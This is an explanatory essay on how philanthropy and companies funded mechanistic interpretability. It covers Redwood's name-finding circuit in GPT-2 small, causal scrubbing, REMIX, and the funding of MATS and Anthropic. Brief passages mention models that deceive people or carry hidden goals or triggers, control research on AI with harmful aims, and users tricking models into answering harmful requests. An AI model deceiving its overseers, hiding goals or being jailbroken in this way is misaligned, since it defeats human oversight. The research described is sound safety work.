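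They measured the preference as the difference between the two names' logits, the scores a language model gives each possible next word before converting them into probabilities. Over 100,000 sentences, the right name scored higher than the wrong one by an average of 3.56, which corresponds to odds of about 35 to 1. It scored higher in 99.3 per cent of the sentences.

The team focused on attention heads, the components that move information between words. At each word, a head divides its attention among that word and the ones before it, then copies information from the words it attends to. GPT-2 small has 144 heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers.

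To find the heads that mattered, the researchers worked backwards from the answer using a technique they called path patching. They ran the model on the original sentence and on a second version with three unrelated names. They then reran the original, replacing one head's output with its output from the second version, but only along the route from that head to one later component. They held the other heads fixed so the change could not spread by another route. If the score difference fell sharply, that route carried information about which name was which. Once they knew which heads produced the answer, they looked for earlier heads that influenced those, and continued back towards the start.

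They ended up with 26 heads of seven types.

| Type of head | Number | Where it looks | What it does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | 2 | From "went" back to the first "John" | Records that "John" came just before "went" |
| Duplicate-token | 3 | From the second "John" to the first | Signals that the name is a repeat, and where it stood before |
| Induction | 4 | From the second "John" to "went" | Provides much the same signal, using the previous-token heads' record |
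| S-inhibition (S for subject) | 4 | From the end of the sentence to the second "John" | Steers the name movers away from "John" |
| Name mover | 3 | From the end of the sentence to "Mary" | Copies "Mary" into the answer |
| Negative name mover | 2 | From the end of the sentence to "Mary" | Lowers the score of "Mary" |
| Backup name mover | 8 | Mostly from the end of the sentence to the names | Takes over when the name movers are switched off |

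In effect, the model identifies the names, rules out the one that occurs twice, and outputs the other. The evidence for some of these roles is strong. When the researchers simulated a name mover attending entirely to one name, that name was among the five highest-scoring words more than 95 per cent of the time, compared with less than 20 per cent for an average head.

They also worked out what the S-inhibition heads tell the name movers. The heads could be passing on the name to avoid or the place where it stood, so the team altered each signal separately. The resulting score difference was close to

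2.31p + 0.99t

where p is 1 if the position signal is right and −1 if it is reversed, and t is 1 for the right name, 0 for an unrelated name and −1 for the wrong one. Position matters more than twice as much as the name. With both signals reversed, the model preferred "John" almost as strongly as it had preferred "Mary".

The backup heads surprised the researchers. When the team switched off all three name movers, the score difference fell by only 5 per cent, because other heads changed their behaviour to compensate. The team suspected that this came from dropout, a training method that randomly disables parts of a network, but didn't test the idea. Anyone who judges a component's importance by removing it has to account for this kind of compensation.

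### How well the explanation held up

Wang and colleagues proposed three tests for a circuit. In each, they switched off heads by replacing each head's output with its average over sentences with unrelated names. F(M) is the average score difference for the whole model, and F(C) is the same average for the circuit alone.

A circuit is faithful if F(C) is close to F(M). The gap was 0.46, so the circuit retained 87 per cent of the model's performance. Completeness is stricter. It requires |F(C without K) − F(M without K)| to stay small whichever set of heads K is removed from both the circuit and the full model. The circuit passed when the researchers removed heads at random or one type at a time. When they searched for the most damaging sets, they found gaps as large as 3.09, nearly the whole effect, so the model evidently had ways of finding the name that the circuit left out. The third test,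 minimality, requires every head to contribute, and each accounted for at least 1 per cent of the score difference.

A smaller circuit, without the backup and negative heads, had a faithfulness gap of 0.1, lower than the full circuit's, but it failed the completeness test more easily. So a circuit can closely reproduce a model's behaviour and still be a poor account of how the model works.

The team also used the explanation to make the model fail. If the model finds the answer by ruling out the repeated name, repeating the other name too should confuse it. When they added a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" in the middle of the prompt, the model preferred the wrong name 23 per cent of the time, up from 0.7 per cent. When the extra sentence mentioned John instead, the figure was 0.4 per cent. The researchers conceded that someone could have found these examples without knowing the circuit.

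The work impressed outsiders. In *A Walkthrough of Interpretability in the Wild*, Nanda called the circuit perhaps the third to be well understood in a real model. But the researchers studied 15 sentence templates in a small model, did not analyse the layers that process each word separately, and could not explain why the S-inhibition heads attend to the positions they do. They had also picked the task partly because a simple procedure solves it.

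### Causal scrubbing

Redwood wanted a general way to score explanations like this one. In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues proposed destroying all the information in a model that should be irrelevant if the explanation is correct, then measuring how well the model still performs. The method has four steps.

1. Write the explanation as a set of claims about which information each part of the model carries.
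2. Take an input and, for each part, choose a substitute at random from the inputs that match it in the respects the explanation says matter to that part. If the explanation says a part does nothing, any input will do.
3. Replace each part's activations with those from its substitute, run the rest of the model and record the error.
4. Repeat this for many inputs, and compare the average error with that of the intact model and that of a model run on random inputs.

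Suppose a small model prices parcels that weigh 1, 2, 3 or 4 kilograms. A parcel costs £1 per kilogram, plus £1 if it is fragile, and all eight combinations of weight and fragility are equally common. Part A of the model calculates the charge for weight, part B calculates the charge for fragility, and the model adds the two and is always right. A researcher who doesn't know this proposes that A only distinguishes light parcels (1 or 2 kilograms) from heavy ones and that B does nothing.

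One test of the proposal uses a sturdy 1-kilogram parcel, which should cost £1. Part A's substitute parcel must be light, so it might weigh 2 kilograms. Part B's can be any parcel, perhaps a fragile one. With these substitutes, the scrubbed model outputs £3, a squared error of 4. The average squared error over all parcels and substitutes is 1, compared with 0 for the intact model and 3 for random inputs. The explanation therefore recovers (3 − 1) / (3 − 0), or 67 per cent, of the model's performance.

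| Explanation | Average squared error | Performance recovered |
|---|---|---|
| Neither part matters | 3 | 0% |
| A distinguishes light from heavy, B does nothing | 1 | 67% |
| A carries the exact weight, B does nothing | 0.5 | 83% |
| A carries the exact weight, B carries fragility | 0 | 100% |

A high score doesn't prove an explanation right, because causal scrubbing can only reject explanations. An explanation that wrongly claimed part A also tracks the parcel's colour would still score 100 per cent, because substitutes that match in colour as well as weight don't hurt performance.

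It rejected, or at least cast doubt on, some of Redwood's own explanations. Accounts of induction heads in a two-layer model, and of a model that checks whether brackets balance, recovered about 20 and 50 per cent. At first the researchers took these scores to mean that the explanations were seriously incomplete. A few months later one of them publicly regretted having been so sure, because an explanation that scores 50 per cent might be mostly right with small omissions, or wrong in essentials. The parcel example has the same problem, because an explanation that misses fragility altogether still gets a respectable-sounding 67 per cent.

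### "Is" or "was"

Ryan Greenblatt, who joined Redwood around the time of its first bootcamp, took on the harder question of how small language models, with two to four layers, predict whether "is" or "was" is more likely to come next. Nobody had reason to expect a neat answer. He picked the question because the choice comes up often in ordinary text and accounts for a relatively large part of a model's prediction error.

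His approach was to rewrite the model's preference as a sum:

preference for "was" = effects of single words + effects of pairs + effects of triples + …

For example, the date "1990" might favour "was" on its own, while a pair of words might have an effect that neither has alone. If a few terms had accounted for most of the preference, he could have described in plain language what the model had learned.

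Instead, Greenblatt found a great many small rules. The model gave a word somewhat more weight if it was capitalised, then a second-order term subtracted part of that effect, and further terms adjusted the result. He read large amounts of web text looking for patterns and could list many of the rules, but he found no compact way to write them down and no obvious way to reproduce the model's choices except by training another model.

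The higher-order terms also required a great deal of computation. A vocabulary of 50,000 words gives 2.5 billion ordered pairs and 125 trillion triples, and Greenblatt's team spent much of its time writing software to handle such calculations. He made more progress with specially built models whose mathematics was easier to expand, but those differed from the models people use.

Greenblatt doesn't think his method worked at the right level of abstraction, so its failure doesn't show that "is" and "was" can't be explained. He also says that larger models mostly don't make things easier, though he studied only small ones. Still, his work is a useful comparison with the name-finding circuit, because interpretability researchers usually choose behaviours they expect to be able to explain. When an experiment confirms one mechanism, they can easily forget to ask how much of the behaviour it accounts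 for, a question Greenblatt asked from the start. Redwood never published most of this work, and his fullest public account of it is a conversation from about three years later.

### REMIX and the change of mind

In October 2022 Redwood invited newcomers to produce many more explanations. *Apply to the Redwood Research Mechanistic Interpretability Experiment (REMIX)* (Nadeau, Xander123 and colleagues, 2022) offered 30 to 50 places in Berkeley that winter. Redwood would pay for participants' time, travel and housing. Participants needed some programming and linear algebra but no experience of interpretability. After a week of training, including reproducing parts of the name-finding result, they would study other behaviours in small groups and test any serious finding with causal scrubbing. Redwood describes REMIX as a month-long programme, though some participants could stay longer.

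The announcement called mechanistic interpretability one of the most promising ways to help prevent an AI takeover. In it, Shlegeris also warned that the existing work was "streetlight interpretability", after the man who looks for his keys under a lamp because the light is better there. He already suspected that the name-finding circuit was less typical of language models than the messy mechanism behind "is" and "was".

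By December, doubts about the research outweighed confidence in it. Shlegeris remembers walking around the empty REMIX classroom during a week's break, wondering whether the research deserved so much of Redwood's effort. The poor causal scrubbing scores and Greenblatt's results had shaken him. He and Greenblatt also felt that published papers had led them to overestimate how much researchers understood. When they listed the safety problems that interpretability was supposed to solve, they very often found an easier solution that didn't require detailed explanations. Similarly, a Redwood project on detecting hidden triggers in models began with ideas from causal scrubbing, but simple methods did better.

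Looking back, Shlegeris says that "what we should have done is not do interpretability, basically". Greenblatt had just called that option "pretty reasonable". But they explain the failure differently. Greenblatt attributes many of the mistakes to inexperience: they were slow to abandon projects and spent too long on software. Shlegeris thinks they should have run quick, simple experiments and reported whatever they saw, like biologists with the first microscope. If those were the main problems, a better-run programme might have learned more from the same grants. Both men were also speaking years later, after Redwood had become known for other research, which may have made the earlier work look worse.

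Redwood has since worked mainly on how to use AI systems safely even if they have harmful aims, and the $36 million grant it received in 2026 was not for interpretability.

### Was the money well spent?

At the end of March 2023, a group of critics posted a long assessment of Redwood on a forum for effective altruism, the movement that supplied most of Redwood's staff and funding. They admired the name-finding paper but thought it no more impressive than two projects that had cost far less: the work on grokking, done mainly by two independent researchers, and the work on latent knowledge, done mainly by two doctoral students.

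The comparison favours the critics' case, as they partly acknowledged. They picked some of the best results from the whole field outside large organisations and left out the many cheap projects that came to nothing. The three papers also share an author, Jacob Steinhardt of Berkeley, who advised Redwood part-time. That fits another of the critics' complaints, that Redwood had too few experienced machine-learning researchers of its own.

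Critics said Redwood received 3.5 times as much funding as Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, which received about $3 million a year, and doubted that its output was 3.5 times better. They seem to have compared Redwood's whole $10.7 million grant of 2022 with one year of the Berkeley centre's income. That grant was meant to last 18 months, and a third of Redwood's money went to the shared office. After adjusting for both, the grant gave Redwood about $4.8 million a year for its own work, or 1.6 times the Berkeley centre's income. The two had similar numbers of people working on catastrophic risks from AI, so Redwood was still more expensive, but by much less than the critics suggested.

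Their criticism of REMIX is harder to answer. They estimated that Redwood had spent 25 to 30 per cent of its money on expanding projects, including REMIX, before it had a research agenda it was confident in. They had also heard that many REMIX participants received too little guidance. They acknowledged that rapid growth had been easier to defend before FTX collapsed, when many people thought AI safety had more money than it could use. Nate Thomas, Redwood's chief executive, replied that two senior people at Open Philanthropy had raised the question of scaling, but he accepted that scaling had been an error. The timing also supports the critics, since Shlegeris lost faith in the research while the programme was still running.

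Steinhardt defended Redwood on other grounds, arguing that the critics' method would make any ambitious programme look bad in its early years. He thought Redwood had chosen good problems but taken too long to notice when an approach wasn't working, mainly in the project on injuries in stories, which he believed it could have judged after a month or two instead of several. The critics replied that they did not object to the choice of problem, and some revised their low opinion of Shlegeris as a researcher.

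The critics also described close ties between Redwood and its main funder. One of Open Philanthropy's two chief executives sat on Redwood's small board, and another board member was married to an Open Philanthropy grantmaker. Two of Redwood's leaders had or had once had relationships with another grantmaker there. Open Philanthropy's staff worked in the office Redwood ran, and Open Philanthropy paid Redwood for the space. The critics suggested that these ties might help explain why such an inexperienced group initially received $10 million, and why Redwood felt little need to publish, since its main funder could learn about the research in person.

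They did not show that the ties had decided any grant. Researchers outside Open Philanthropy had praised the founders, and the Survival and Flourishing Fund had also given money. But Open Philanthropy's public pages on the grants state Redwood's mission and the sums without explaining the size of the grants or what results would count as success. Outsiders therefore had little evidence for checking the funder's judgement. Companies also have conflicts of interest, but a company that misjudges its own research loses its own money.

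### What lasted

The name-finding circuit has become a standard test case. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* turns criteria much like Redwood's into statistical tests and applies them to six published circuits. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) studies why GPT-2 small sometimes fails at the name-finding task, which was chosen because the model gets only some of the sentences right, the answers are easy to score, and the findings could be compared with a known circuit. Theorists have treated both path patching and causal scrubbing as special cases of causal abstraction, a mathematical account of when a simple description faithfully represents a complicated system.

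Few people may know who funded the discovery of the circuit. In *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026), GPT-5 describes the circuit's main types of attention head fairly well but attributes the discovery to Anthropic. Anthropic's unpublished research did help Redwood begin, but Anthropic had not published anything comparable on a real language model by November 2022. Redwood's grants paid for people to spend months on a model of no commercial value. This is good evidence that philanthropy led to the result sooner, though an academic group could have attempted something similar on an open-weight model once Anthropic had published its circuits work.

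The programme also gave newcomers a start. *Circuit Discovery*, a teaching page from David Bau's lab, lists the first author, Kevin Wang, as a first-year student at Harvard. Shlegeris thinks that perhaps most of the 40 or so people who attended the first general bootcamp now work on AI safety, but says many would have done so anyway. There is no comparable figure for REMIX.

Redwood's negative verdict may have been as valuable as the circuit. A company has reasons not to announce that its interpretability work is disappointing if it has hired a large team and told customers and regulators about its progress. Shlegeris says some Anthropic staff share his frustration but don't talk about it. Outsiders can't check this claim, and he used to compete with Anthropic for recruits. Redwood depended on a funder that cared more about AI safety than about any one method, so it could drop interpretability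 and still hope for its next grant.

Redwood could have made more use of this freedom. Its doubts appeared in the REMIX announcement and in scattered comments, including one in early 2023 in which a Redwood researcher suggested that too much effort might be going into interpretability. A full report on "is" and "was" in 2023 would have given other researchers a hard example to test their methods on, just as the field was turning to sparse autoencoders. The verdict also didn't put off the main funder, which was still inviting applications for interpretability research in 2025. Companies can be this candid too. In December 2025, three years after Shlegeris's week in the empty classroom, Google DeepMind's team publicly turned away from ambitious reverse-engineering.

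## Whether philanthropy created the field that companies later funded: careers and founding money

Some people who learned interpretability at Redwood kept working on it elsewhere. Many defenders of philanthropy have careers like these in mind, since a company that wants an interpretability team needs people to hire.

### The seeding argument and its rival

The case that philanthropy seeded the field rests on five claims:

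1. Donors who worried about AI paid people to learn interpretability when few employers wanted it.
2. They kept the first independent research groups going.
3. Their money and attention made a fringe interest respectable, so talented students chose it.
4. Companies then hired these people and scaled up their methods.
5. Without the donors, companies would have had fewer people and ideas to draw on, and would have started later or done less.

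The last claim is the crux, because the other four could all be true of money that changed very little.

The rival account is that interpretability would have developed without donors. Google and OpenAI employed the people who did the founding work, and university researchers were studying the insides of language models by 2016. Companies also had their own reasons to continue, since a model that nobody understands is hard to repair and hard to sell to a hospital or a bank. Able people looking for interesting problems would have found this one sooner or later. If that is right, donors mostly paid for training that companies would otherwise have provided, often for people who would have ended up in the same jobs.

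Both views came up on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026. In *The AI people have been right a lot*, Matthews (2026) recalls going to an effective altruism conference in 2015 and thinking that the worry about AI there was a distraction. Chris Olah, then at Google, was among those worried. Matthews, who now works for Coefficient Giving, regrets dismissing the worry and credits Olah with more or less founding mechanistic interpretability. A commenter named Henry, who admitted knowing little about the field, replied that AI companies "would likely have been incentivised to do this work regardless", because customers don't want a black box.

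The first replies defended interpretability's progress. Ben Stewart, another commenter, then pointed out that Henry was asking whether the safety community had made the research start earlier or grow faster. As evidence, someone compared citations of each company's recent interpretability papers with an outside rating of its safety practices. By this rough count, Anthropic and Google DeepMind were ahead of OpenAI, and all three were far ahead of everyone else. Such a gap would be odd if customers' dislike of black boxes were the main cause, since every AI company has customers.

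The count came from a quick search, and large laboratories publish more of everything. Even a careful count would only show that companies with safety-minded staff do more interpretability research, not that donors' money was the reason. Olah belonged to the community that Matthews describes, but Google paid Olah's salary. A movement can influence a field through ideas and friendships alone, so its philanthropists don't automatically deserve credit for what it achieves.

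Neel Nanda, who leads Google DeepMind's mechanistic interpretability team, answers Henry's argument more directly. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice non-profit, he says he used to assume that if a safety measure would make a company money, someone there was already working on it. He now thinks this is badly wrong. He says staff rush to fix product faults, usually by adding training examples, and nobody wants to try an unproven method. Nanda expects the usual fix to fail for a model that deceives people, so he thinks somebody has to develop alternatives in advance. He has an interest in saying so as the head of a safety team, but he is also describing from experience how companies make such decisions. His argument supports having safety-minded people inside companies, but it doesn't establish whether donors had to pay for their training.

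### Where the researchers came from

Olah is the hardest case for the argument that philanthropy seeded the field. He spent four years at Google Brain, one of Google's AI research groups, and then led OpenAI's interpretability team until December 2020, according to the interview *Chris Olah on what the hell is going on inside neural networks* (2021). He then left to help start Anthropic. He has no degree, and in 2012 he took a $100,000 Thiel Fellowship, which encourages gifted young people to go straight into research or business instead of university. The fellowship was a form of private generosity, but it wasn't aimed at AI safety. In the interview he hopes that interpretability will make AI safer, but he also talks about it as a naturalist might, saying that if an alien organism could do what neural networks do, biologists would be fighting for the right to study it. Companies paid for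 nearly all his interpretability work, and he would probably have done it even if there had been no safety donors.

Nanda's career owes more to non-profits. After a mathematics degree at Cambridge, he had an offer from the trading firm Jane Street. He had been reading about the dangers of AI since he was about 14 but had done nothing about them. On a free call with 80,000 Hours, the adviser annoyed him by repeatedly telling him to work on AI safety, but the call put him in touch with researchers whose jobs he could imagine doing. He spent a year trying out internships at DeepMind, Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute and Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI. Olah then hired him as roughly the fourth member of Anthropic's interpretability team. The team had more than 25 members by 2025.

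He left after a few months and worked independently, supported by the $70,000 from Open Philanthropy. When the podcast AXRP (2023) interviewed him, he was also producing materials to help others enter the field. He joined Google DeepMind around the start of 2023 and took over its team within months, when the team's leader stepped down.

The grant therefore covered a gap between Nanda's jobs at Anthropic and DeepMind, and he hardly needed the money to stay in the field. It may have mattered more for his teaching, since a company has little reason to pay for beginners' guides that its competitors' future staff will use. By 2025 Nanda had also mentored about 50 people, seven of whom were working at frontier AI companies. The careers advice looks more decisive than the grant, because Nanda could have taken the job at Jane Street and says the call was part of the reason he didn't.

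A grant paid directly for Sam Marks's postdoctoral position in David Bau's laboratory. Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University* (2023) records the award of $116,072 that September. Marks worked on sparse feature circuits there and then moved to Anthropic, where he led a study of whether auditors can discover a model's hidden goal. His career closely fits the seeding argument, in which a donor pays for a researcher's early work and a company then hires the researcher. But Bau already had other funding, including more than half a million dollars from the same donor, and might have found a place for Marks anyway. In that case, the grant's effect would have been to let Bau hire the next person on his list.

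Arthur Conmy passed through several philanthropic programmes in a row. He co-wrote Redwood's paper on the name-finding circuit. The Long-Term Future Fund then paid him for six months to work with Nanda, partly on why that circuit contains heads that lower the score of the right name. He also went through MATS, the training programme, and now runs a DeepMind team that tries to use interpretability in Google's products. The grantmakers' page about him, AI Risk Mitigation Fund's *Arthur Conmy*, gives the Redwood paper as a reason for choosing him. Each later funder picked someone whose ability an earlier one had helped to reveal, so Conmy's success reflects well on all of them but can't show which of them he needed.

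Some grants were very small. Open Philanthropy's *Adam Jermyn independent AI alignment research* records $19,231 for Jermyn, who later became a core contributor to Anthropic's first sparse autoencoder paper. A grant that covers a few months' living costs can enable someone to change fields, but it may also go to someone who has already decided to.

Investors funded Lee Sharkey's work at Conjecture, donors funded most of his work at Apollo Research, and investors now fund his work at Goodfire. He brought parameter decomposition to Goodfire, which makes this a clear example of a company hiring a grant-funded researcher and scaling up the method. Goodfire's founders, however, came from other companies. Eric Ho and Dan Balsam had worked together at a recruitment software company, and Tom McGrath had helped start DeepMind's interpretability team. Philanthropists helped train people Goodfire later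 hired, but the company could have started without philanthropic funding.

### MATS and the people who pay for it

MATS, originally the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme, is the largest organised route into this work. It lasts 12 weeks, in Berkeley or London. Each participant receives $1,250 a week to live on and $2,000 a week for computing, which comes to $39,000 before housing, meals and staff. Most participants who apply for an extension can stay for another 6 to 12 months. MATS has had 631 participants since late 2021, according to its *Advance your career in AI alignment & security*.

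Almost all of MATS's money comes from one source. Its *Financial Transparency* lists cash donations of $20.9 million in 2025. Open Philanthropy and Good Ventures, the foundation of Moskovitz and Tuna, gave $20.0 million of that, or 96 per cent. In 2024 MATS received $6.2 million, at least 54 per cent of it from Open Philanthropy. Asked about fundraising, Ryan Kidd of MATS said the programme was "well-funded by Coefficient Giving" but keen to expand.

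The companies that hire MATS alumni have given the programme much less. MATS lists computing credits and subscriptions worth about $35,000 from Anthropic, $100,000 from Google and $120,000 from OpenAI, and no cash from any of them. They contribute more through their employees' time, which doesn't appear in the accounts. Nanda and Anthropic's Evan Hubinger both mentor mainly through MATS, and alumni repeatedly mention Hubinger when they describe the programme.

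A company that pays to train a newcomer may lose that person to a competitor, so each company would rather another paid. Donors who don't mind which employer benefits can pay for the training instead, and this is probably where their money is hardest to replace. But Anthropic now runs its own fellowship, so companies will pay for some training once they need enough people.

MATS reports that 75 per cent of its alumni work in AI alignment, transparency or security. A year earlier, *Apply to MATS 9.0* put the figure at 80 per cent for those who had finished before 2025, with more than 200 people at employers such as Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Britain's AI Security Institute. One in ten had co-founded an organisation. These figures cover all of AI safety, not just interpretability. Alumni who work on interpretability include Joseph Bloom, who leads the AI Security Institute's work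 on model transparency, and several of the researchers behind the refusal result.

*MATS alumni impact analysis*, a 2024 survey, found that 78 per cent of the early alumni who replied were doing alignment research, but only 46 per cent of those asked had replied. The true share could be anywhere from 36 per cent, if none of the others were in the field, to 90 per cent, if all of them were. Not everyone who stays in AI works on safety, either. Two alumni at Anthropic said they worked on pretraining, the stage that gives a model most of its abilities, though one of them combined it with alignment work.

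Even an accurate count would not show how many of these people needed MATS. About 2,200 people applied for roughly 120 places in summer 2026, and anyone who can beat those odds has a good chance of getting into the field without it. If 90 of the 120 end up working on AI safety, and 50 of them would have done so anyway, the programme has added 40 people. But if employers had a fixed number of posts, those 40 displaced other candidates, and the field gained only the difference in ability between the two groups.

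Alumni's explanations partly fit this worry. In an unsigned analysis of a 2025 MATS survey, 32 respondents said the programme had improved their skills, 30 that it had strengthened their CV, 24 that it had given them useful contacts and 21 that a mentor had written them a reference. Better skills add something to the field. A better CV or reference may only decide who gets the job, though it also helps employers choose well among hundreds of unknown applicants.

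MATS could learn more about its effect on careers by comparing applicants who scored close to its cutoff. In 2026 it gave applicants to its main research track a composite score, and about the top 600 went through to the last stage. Applicants just above and just below the cutoff must have been very similar, so if their careers diverge over the next few years, the programme is the most likely reason. The comparison would need a lot of people, because most of those just above the cutoff didn't get a place either.

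The best evidence in MATS's favour is the founding of Apollo Research. Apollo's head, Marius Hobbhahn, writes on MATS's website that Apollo "almost certainly would not have happened without MATS", because its founders got to know one another's work there before committing to anything. This is a testimonial, but Hobbhahn was one of those founders and gives a specific reason. If he is right, donors' funding of MATS led to Apollo, which developed parameter decomposition, the method Goodfire took up. No other interpretability method can be traced so completely from donors to a company. The weak point is that Sharkey had already been working on how to take networks apart at Conjecture, and might have reached the same idea wherever he went next.

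### Donors who bought shares

Some of the companies' founding money came from people better known as philanthropists. The earliest example was an ordinary grant of $30 million, which Open Philanthropy promised OpenAI in March 2017. The grant also gave Holden Karnofsky, Open Philanthropy's executive director, a seat on OpenAI's board. OpenAI already had rich backers, and Open Philanthropy said at the time that it expected most of the benefit to come from the partnership, particularly from a say in OpenAI's approach to safety, rather than from the money.

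The grant probably did little for the circuits research, and it may have done harm. In the Forum exchange, Stewart suggests that a stronger criticism than Henry's would be that early safety efforts, including help for OpenAI in its first years, started the race to build advanced AI sooner and sped it up. He hadn't studied the history closely enough to say whether this was true. If it was, philanthropists helped create the field partly by bringing on sooner the problem it is meant to solve.

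Anthropic's founders raised their first money by selling shares. *Eleven OpenAI Employees Break Off to Establish Anthropic, Raise $124 Million* (AI Business, 2 June 2021) reports that Jaan Tallinn led the round. The other investors it names are Moskovitz, Eric Schmidt, the technology executive James McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic promised to develop tools for making large models more interpretable, and Amodei expected the company to concentrate on research for the time being.

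On 29 April 2022 Anthropic announced that it had raised $580 million in its next round, which was much larger, according to SiliconANGLE's *AI research company Anthropic raises $580M in funding* (2022). Sam Bankman-Fried, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, led the round. Other investors included two of his close colleagues, Caroline Ellison and Nishad Singh, as well as Tallinn, McClave and the Center for Emerging Risk Research. Anthropic had about 40 employees at the time.

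Few of these investors were ordinary venture capitalists. Tallinn, Moskovitz and Schmidt all fund AI safety or interpretability through their philanthropies. Bankman-Fried was the best-known advocate of getting rich to give the money away. *AI safety funder bulletin* describes the Center for Emerging Risk Research, a Swiss non-profit, as making donations and also investing for profit in the areas it cares about.

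Whether such an investment counts as philanthropy depends on what the investor gave up. Suppose a donor pays $10 million for shares that an ordinary investor would have valued at $7 million. The donor has given $3 million and invested $7 million. If an ordinary investor would have paid the full $10 million, the donor gave nothing, however generous the motive, and the company would have had the same money anyway.

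Nobody outside the negotiations knows what an ordinary investor would have paid for Anthropic in 2021. The company had nothing to sell and planned to do research first, which would have deterred many investors. But its founders had led much of the work on GPT-3, the most impressive language model of its day, and a team like that can usually raise money. The shares have since become enormously valuable, and FTX's bankruptcy estate sold its stake at a large profit to repay creditors, but those gains don't show what the investors expected when they invested.

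The answer affects how much credit philanthropy deserves for some well-known results. Anthropic published its work on transformer circuits and induction heads between the two rounds, about a year or more before it sold access to a model. The $124 million therefore paid for these results, which appear to have had no philanthropic support because no grant funded them. That sum is about six times what Redwood had received by early 2023. If even a fifth of it was a gift in the sense above, that gift exceeded Redwood's entire income up to then.

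It is probably fairest to treat this money as a separate category. The founders had already decided to leave OpenAI and would most likely have found other backers, so the donors can't take credit for creating Anthropic. But they may have affected what it did in its first two years. A venture capitalist who wanted an early product might have been less patient with a team studying how one- and two-layer models work.

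Money could eventually flow the other way on a much larger scale. A participant in the Forum exchange notes that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. The participant values the pledge at $37.8 billion, based on the company's valuation in early 2026, which is nearly ten times what Coefficient Giving had ever paid out.

### An older field that used other words

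*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes interpretability research from before 2020 or 2021, when histories that credit philanthropy with seeding the field often begin. By 2016, researchers in natural language processing, the branch of computer science concerned with human language, were testing what neural networks had learned about grammar. They trained probes and studied single neurons and attention patterns. BlackboxNLP, a workshop for this research, began in 2018 and immediately became one of the most popular in the discipline. The discipline's main conference gave the subject its own track in 2020, a year before Open Philanthropy's first grants to Redwood.

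Olah introduced the phrase "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020, while working on image models, to distinguish research on circuits from saliency maps. Saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that influenced a decision, made up most interpretability research on images at the time. The circuits approach was new in computer vision, but when Olah and others turned to language models in 2021, researchers had already been examining those models' components for years. Saphra and Wiegreffe consider the newcomers' goals and methods a direct continuation of the older work, though they credit the discovery of induction heads with going further by explaining how pairs of heads interact.

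The word "mechanistic" gradually came to describe people more than methods. Strictly, it should mean research that establishes a causal mechanism inside a network. In practice it can mean any study of a model's internals, any work by the newer community, or all interpretability. In a 2022 guide to the field, Nanda counted activation patching, which restores a model's activations one at a time, as mechanistic, but not ROME, which depends on it. Nanda credited the technique to the ROME paper, but Saphra and Wiegreffe trace it to two academic papers from 2020. Redwood's path patching refines the same idea, so the best-known result that philanthropy paid for relied on a tool from the older community.

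Saphra and Wiegreffe come from that community and have reason to stress that it came first, which makes their praise for the newcomers more telling. They credit the newcomers with interpretability's new popularity and mention millions of dollars in grants from effective altruist charities. They describe the appeal to established academics: "Students need advisors. Funders need grant recipients. There is free pizza." (The pizza refers to student societies at elite universities that discuss AI risk over meals.) They also expected that if the safety community lost interest, some of the money would go but others would continue the research.

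Dan Hendrycks, the director of the Center for AI Safety, agrees that money mattered but thinks it did harm. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* quotes him calling the surge of interest in mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and attributing it to the views of Anthropic's leaders and "associated grantmakers". He may exaggerate their influence because he dislikes the trend, but two people who benefited from the surge also think that grants helped to cause it.

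The evidence that donors made the subject respectable is weaker. David Krueger of the University of Montreal told Transformer, a publication funded mainly by Coefficient Giving, that until recently most academics considered people who worried about AI catastrophe very fringe. Saphra compared the feeling to being suspicious of someone recruiting for a religion. The newcomers often kept their distance from academia too. Until mid-2023 they published mostly on blogs and forums, and some argued against publishing at all because it might help companies build more powerful models. Academics who read the work complained that it reinvented their own. An association with safety donors may have put off as many professors as it attracted, though it drew in students.

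Estimates of the field's growth depend on which community one counts. 80,000 Hours describes mechanistic interpretability as growing from a handful of people to perhaps hundreds in five years. That initial handful excludes everyone who had already been attending the BlackboxNLP workshop. Donors can take some credit for the increase, but they built on existing work. Without them, companies would still have had published methods and doctoral students who knew how to use them.

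Some of those methods turned out to be the practical ones. Nanda told 80,000 Hours that he had become "a big convert to probes", which he acknowledged were much older than mechanistic interpretability. His team found that a probe could recognise a harmful request even when a user had tricked the model into answering it, and that it used little enough computing power to check every conversation. Google could have taken the technique directly from the academic literature.

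## How much each kind of funder has spent

AI companies rarely say what they spend on interpretability, and philanthropists often give general support without earmarking any of it for interpretability, so comparing the two takes a lot of guesswork. Under plausible middle assumptions, companies and investors spent about $35 million in 2024 and philanthropists about $6 million, a ratio of roughly six to one. Under other assumptions, the ratio ranges from nearly one to one up to 45 to one.

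### Grants labelled as interpretability

The narrowest count of philanthropic money includes only grants that Open Philanthropy described as being for interpretability research. Seven such grants add up to about $2.9 million.

| Recipient | Award date | Amount | Length |
|---|---|---|---|
| David Bau, Northeastern University | November 2022 | $562,128 | Two years |
| Sam Marks's position in Bau's laboratory | September 2023 | $72,062 | Not stated |
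| David Bau, Northeastern University | 2024 | $1,095,017 | Two years |
| Atticus Geiger's research group | Not stated | $737,000 | Two years |
| Leap Labs | Not stated | $230,000 | Not stated |
| FAR AI, for Alex Tamkin's project | Not stated | $100,000 | Not stated |
| Neel Nanda | Not stated | $70,000 | Not stated |

Three-fifths of the money went to Bau's laboratory, and the largest award was Open Philanthropy's *Northeastern University Large Language Model Interpretability Research 2024* (2024). Geiger's grant also covered teaching materials and a mentorship programme, according to Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy made its award to Leap Labs mainly on an outside adviser's recommendation, according to Longterm Wiki's *Leap Labs*, a copy of the grant record on a reference site about AI risk.

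The total is a minimum because the same site lists more than 2,600 grants by Open Philanthropy, and some with vaguer descriptions must have paid for interpretability. Amounts also change after publication. Open Philanthropy first listed $116,072 for Marks's position, then changed it to $72,062 in September 2025. Marks's move to Anthropic might explain the reduction, but the funder gives no reason.

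### General grants and other philanthropists

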